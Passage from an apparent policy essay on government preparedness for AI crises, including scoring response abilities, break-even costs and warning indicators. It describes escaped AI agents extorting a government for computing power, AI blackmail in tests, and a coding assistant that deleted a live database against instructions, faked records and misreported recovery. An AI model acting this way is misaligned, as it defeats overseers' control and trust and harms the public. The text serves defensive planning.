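A designer who can run only one version of a game can still estimate how much depends on the premise by redoing the arithmetic. In Dark Winter's projection, lowering the number of people each case infects from ten to three cuts the fourth generation from 3 million cases to 81,000. In a coercion game, the designer could recalculate the attacker's leverage with a shorter repair time or a less believable promise, and report the point at which giving in stops making sense.

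The wording of a finding matters as much as the list of assumptions, because officials repeat the finding without the list. No game can support a finding as broad as "The exercise showed that AI can force a government to hand over a data centre." A better wording is "Four of six groups handed over the data centre after we told them that the AI could restore the water and had kept its earlier promises." This puts the premise in the same sentence as the result, so officials are less likely to omit it.

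## Planning for several levels of AI capability at once

Governments usually estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then prepare first for those with the highest expected loss. This works for floods, because officials have decades of records, but works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. Suppose an attacker using AI could do $100 billion of damage to a country's power grid. An expert who sees one chance in 1,000 of an attack like this in the next decade puts the expected loss at $100 million, while one who sees one chance in ten puts it at $10 billion. A flood with an expected loss of $1 billion would rank above the attack on the first estimate and below it on the second.

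Capability-based planning avoids this ranking. Planners choose which response abilities to build by testing them against many scenarios instead of one forecast. Mengesha and colleagues recommend this approach for AI because experts' estimates of when advanced systems will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Officials can work out who would notice an AI model copying itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need without knowing how likely the event is. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, similarly advise governments to settle how they will make decisions about AI cyberattacks before they know the attackers' exact abilities and timing.

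Britain and the United States already use scenarios in this way for other emergencies, but the US scenarios led officials to prepare mainly for one kind of event. In the 2000s, officials used 15 planning scenarios to draw up a national list of response abilities. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism too. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the same scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

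### Finding the premise that carries a plan

Planners who already have a plan can start with its assumptions. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the RAND researcher James Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and "vulnerable" if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. Planners look for assumptions that are both, then choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing. They also take shaping actions to make failure less likely and hedging actions to prepare for it.

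An emergency plan for an escaped AI that puts network engineers and disaster managers in charge assumes that the AI will not ask for anything. A planner can test whether the plan depends on this assumption by removing it and rereading the plan. If the AI offers to restore a city's water in return for computing power, nobody in the plan has the authority to answer, and the engineers may shut down the machines that could restore the supply. The assumption could also prove false, since criminals have used AI for extortion and AI models have attempted blackmail in tests.

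A signpost would be an AI making a threat outside a test. As a shaping action, the government could require developers to test new models for threatening behaviour. As a hedge, it could decide in advance who would respond to a demand from an AI.

Dewar's method is quick, but it works on one plan at a time and depends on planners noticing their own assumptions. The assumptions people have held longest are the hardest to notice. A systematic set of scenarios can help, because some will contradict an assumption that nobody thought to write down.

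### How the 2026 framework works

Mengesha and colleagues build their scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no axes from a list of six. The axes for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three axes give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. They want the scenarios to differ as much as possible, regardless of how likely each one is.

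They then list 65 response abilities, each consisting of an action and its target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. Raters compare each ability with each scenario, writing down their reasons before they give a score. They begin with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for the ability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government put it together in time, without preparing for it specifically?
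- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

Raters then score only the applicable abilities, from 1 to 3, on effectiveness and on externalities, or side effects. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities range from money and effort alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were barely at risk. Separate scales prevent a powerful but destructive ability from getting the same middling score as a mild one.

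A government then picks a decision rule that reflects its priorities and counts the scenarios in which each ability meets it:

| Rule | The ability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are no more than 2 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects are no more than 2 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 |
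| Indispensable | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | It is indispensable and the scenario threatens human existence |

In the pilot, most rules produced nearly the same order, with coordination within government and joint international action near the top. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use counted in 32 per cent. Coordination was useful in almost every scenario but rarely changed the outcome.

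These results are provisional, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Where no government has tried a response, the ratings for it are informed guesses. The framework also assumes a generally competent government and does not measure what any real government can do. The ranking was similar under different rules, but that could change once someone rates the other 52 abilities.

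For a planner interested in coercion, the choice of axes is a bigger problem than the small sample. None of the six axes covers whether the attacker makes a demand, so two scenarios that differ only in that respect fit the same combination, and the researchers keep the more severe one. An attacker who is bargaining holds some harm back, so the scenario without a demand will often be the more severe. The framework could therefore produce a library of mostly disruption scenarios, even though nobody had decided to leave coercion out. Adding a demand as a fourth axis in each class would solve this, but it would double the combinations per class from eight to 16.

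### Three responses and four scenarios

A smaller matrix shows what the extra axis would add. It has two axes: whether the attacker is a state using AI or an independent AI, and whether the attacker makes a demand. They give four scenarios:

1. A state uses AI to black out a region and delay a military deployment.
2. Escaped AI agents damage water and power systems and do not communicate.
3. A state that can black out the region threatens to do so unless the government cancels an arms sale.
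4. Escaped AI agents offer to restore the water supply in ten cities in return for a data centre.

The planner is considering three responses. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for the first two, which are backup communications and targeted shutdown of infected machines. The third is a policy on responding to demands. It would cover who may answer, how engineers would check that the sender controls the harm, what the government could offer, and whether it could legally take over a private data centre.

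In these illustrative ratings, E is effectiveness, X is side effects, and N marks a response with no substitute.

| Response | 1. State, disruption | 2. AI, disruption | 3. State, coercion | 4. AI, coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown | E2, X2 | E3, X2, N | E2, X2 | E2, X3 |
| Backup communications | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N | E2, X1 | E2, X1, N |
| Policy on demands | Not applicable | Not applicable | E2, X2 | E2, X2, N |

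A planner who ran only the two disruption scenarios would miss the policy on demands, which applies to neither, and would overrate targeted shutdown. Targeted shutdown works best against agents that make no demands, but in the fourth scenario it might destroy the controls the agents need to restore the water, so its side-effects score rises to 3.

Nothing can replace the policy in the fourth scenario because nobody has handled such a situation before. Diplomats could improvise an answer to a foreign government using existing channels and precedents, but a cabinet facing an AI and a 72-hour deadline would have neither.

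| Rule and scenarios | Targeted shutdown | Backup communications | Policy on demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret, disruption only | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| No regret, all four | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Indispensable, disruption only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Indispensable, all four | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Even with all four scenarios, the policy comes last under the "no regret" rule, because it is useful only against demands and so can count in at most two of the four. Under the "indispensable" rule, it ties with targeted shutdown. The counts also depend on the mix of scenarios. If the planner added six more disruption scenarios, the policy's "no regret" score would fall from two in four to two in ten, although a demand would be no less likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody weights the scenarios, the mix of scenarios in the library acts as the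 weighting.

The planner can also vary what the AI is able to do:

| What the AI can do | Evidence | What it could offer the victim | Effect on the three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data from office networks | Shown in the field | A promise not to publish the data | The policy helps; a shutdown comes too late for data already copied |
| Stop a city's water but not restore it | Only assumed | Nothing for that city, though it could promise to spare the next | Shutdown and backup communications matter most |
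| Stop the water and restore it on demand | Only assumed | Restoring the supply | The policy matters most; a shutdown may backfire |

The policy on demands is useful at the lowest and highest levels of AI capability. It is less useful in between, where the AI can do great damage but cannot undo it. Backup communications help at every level. A planner can therefore justify both measures without predicting which level AI will reach, while the case for targeted shutdown depends more on the details.

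### When preparation pays

The matrix does not include costs, but a simple rule can account for them. Preparation is worthwhile when the probability of the crisis, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid, exceeds the cost of preparing. The loss avoided is usually much smaller than the total loss, because most preparation prevents only part of the harm.

The water example gives a way to estimate it for the policy on demands. With the original figures, refusing the offer costs the country $18 billion on average, and paying costs $11 billion, including the data centre. A cabinet that wrongly refuses therefore loses $7 billion. If having a policy and rehearsing it raises the chance of the right choice by 20 percentage points, it saves $1.4 billion on average in such a crisis. Suppose the policy costs $5 million over five years, and that the other two responses have the costs and benefits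 shown here:

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided in a crisis | Worth it at 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 5%? | At 20%? | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on demands | $5 million | $1.4 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.36% |
| Backup communications | $240 million | $6 billion | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Targeted shutdown | $2 billion | $20 billion | No | No | No | Yes | 10% |

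Each percentage is the chance, over five years, of a crisis in which that response would help. The chance is lower for the policy, which helps only against an attacker with a demand, than for backup communications, which help in all four scenarios.

Mengesha and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios because that would bring back the forecasts they are trying to avoid. Calculating a break-even probability avoids most of that problem, since a planner then needs to know only whether the true probability is above or below it. One official who puts the chance of an AI making a serious demand at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent can both support the policy. But if they disagree as widely about the chance of a crisis that needs targeted shutdown, they will still disagree about whether to pay for it.

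The rule depends on an estimate of the loss avoided, which may be as uncertain as the probability. A government may also reasonably spend more than the rule allows to avoid a catastrophe from which it could not recover. The rule can also understate the value of general preparations such as backup communications, which are useful in storms and ordinary cyberattacks too.

### Signs that a premise is failing

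Mengesha and colleagues say which abilities a government needs but not when it should pay for the expensive ones. Intelligence agencies have long handled similar decisions by listing warning signs in advance. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this practice to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. In the Cold War, for example, preparations to launch missiles would have been an indicator, and a report of crews fuelling them would have been an indication.

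They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in unfamiliar situations
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, run from normal operation to an emergency in which nobody can contain the system. At level 1, researchers see the behaviour only in tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Higher levels describe repeated patterns, then serious harm.

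The levels are hard to apply because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not make clear whether a case must show all the signs of level 4 or only some. Those signs include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. In one of their examples, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and told its operator that recovery was impossible. They link the case to three indicators, and it involved both concealment and harm. This single incident at one company would put the world at level 4 if some of the signs are enough, but it would count as an isolated incident, which belongs at level 2, if all of them are required. They take no position on the current level.

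A threat or demand is not among the seven indicators, and their 11 groups of documented examples do not include Anthropic's blackmail tests, published eight months earlier. Someone watching only for these signs might see that an AI had escaped control but would not be looking for evidence that it could bargain. A planner can add signposts for the premises that matter most to coercion:

| Premise | Sign that it is failing | What to do then |
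|---|---|---|
| A capable security team will find an AI intruder within days | An AI stays hidden for a month in a well-defended network | Give attackers lasting access in new games |
| An AI cannot restore what it has shut down | A model stops and restarts realistic industrial equipment in a test | Add reversible blackouts, and pay for faster manual repairs |
| An AI does not threaten people unless somebody tells it to | An AI makes an unprompted demand outside a test | Rehearse the policy on demands with ministers |
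| Victims have no reason to trust an AI's promises | The same AI keeps its word to a series of victims | Run games in which the AI has a good record |

Each sign needs an action and a person responsible for it. OpenAI had an alarm before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the test went on.

People also explain away warnings that contradict their beliefs. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes how American analysts saw Communist forces gathering before the Tet Offensive of 1968 but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. The paper defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. Dewar's signposts should give early warning of such developments.

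Langan Riekhof and Lin sort such surprises into six categories:

| Source of surprise | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| A scientific breakthrough | Penicillin |
| Its timing | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, years before American intelligence expected it |
| A new use for existing technology | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Rapid adoption | Smartphones |
| Long-term side effects | Asbestos, which turned out to cause cancer |
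| Several technologies combining | The internet together with personal computers and smartphones |

They suggest that the greatest risk may come less from failing to forecast a particular advance than from unplanned uses and long-term effects. Coercion is a use of AI, so it could spread without any new technical ability. Hacking tests would have given little warning of the criminal who had Claude study victims' finances to set ransoms. A planner who follows only test scores may notice when an AI can break into a water company but miss the first time somebody uses that access to make a demand.

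The Hoover paper's main case is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, which shocked American policymakers but few AI researchers, who had followed China's progress in published papers. Policymakers spoke to researchers too rarely, and many officials assumed that better AI always required better chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuous scanning of papers, patents and commercial activity, and an official devil's advocate who makes leaders consider events they think unlikely. They also want reviews of each surprise to examine why leaders failed to prepare as well as why analysts failed to warn them.

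### The Pentagon's duty to look ahead

The US defence department must now by law assess where advanced AI is heading. The requirement comes from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress told the department to set up the committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, by 1 April 2026.

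The committee must analyse how AI models and related technologies could develop over several time horizons, including any progress towards artificial general intelligence. It must also assess how adversaries' technology, operations and military doctrine might change, and develop ways to defend against adversaries' use of advanced AI. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

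Because Congress asks for possible paths over several periods, the committee does not have to settle on one forecast. But it is not required to run wargames or test how well the department could respond to the futures the committee describes. Its threat analysis covers adversaries' AI, which leaves out two of the four scenarios in the matrix. The committee must consider how people can override the department's own AI systems, but Congress does not specifically ask about an escaped AI without state backing.

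Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. The law does not require an announcement, so work may have begun without one. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that its busy senior members will delegate the work to people who will write a report that satisfies Congress and postpone the harder disagreements. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a briefing on its plans.

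### The cost of more scenarios

A committee that meets four times cannot work through dozens of scenarios, and most planning staffs face a similar limit. Mengesha and colleagues say they covered only 13 abilities because they lacked working hours, not because the method was flawed. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 comparisons. If each took ten minutes and three experts rated every one, the work would take about 910 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's time. A government can spare that much time, but few people know enough about both AI and emergency response to do the work well. Playing each scenario four times, in two-hour runs with 12 players, would take nearly 2,700 hours, much of it from senior officials.

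Planners can keep the cost down by rating many scenarios on paper and playing only those where the ratings are uncertain and the result would change what they buy. In the small matrix, backup communications score well in every scenario, so another game would do little to strengthen the case for them. The fourth scenario is worth playing because nobody knows how ministers would respond to an AI's offer.

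Spreading attention too thinly is a more serious worry than the hours involved. In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated abilities, none of which had a substitute. If that is right, a government that half-funds every ability on a long list may be unable to handle any of those crises, and it would do better to prepare fully for a few. More scenarios can help it choose those few, but only if officials use the ratings to drop some responses as well as to add others.

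Some useful steps need little money or attention. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. An agency that already runs a disruption game can add one message containing a demand and give the players ten minutes to decide who would answer it.
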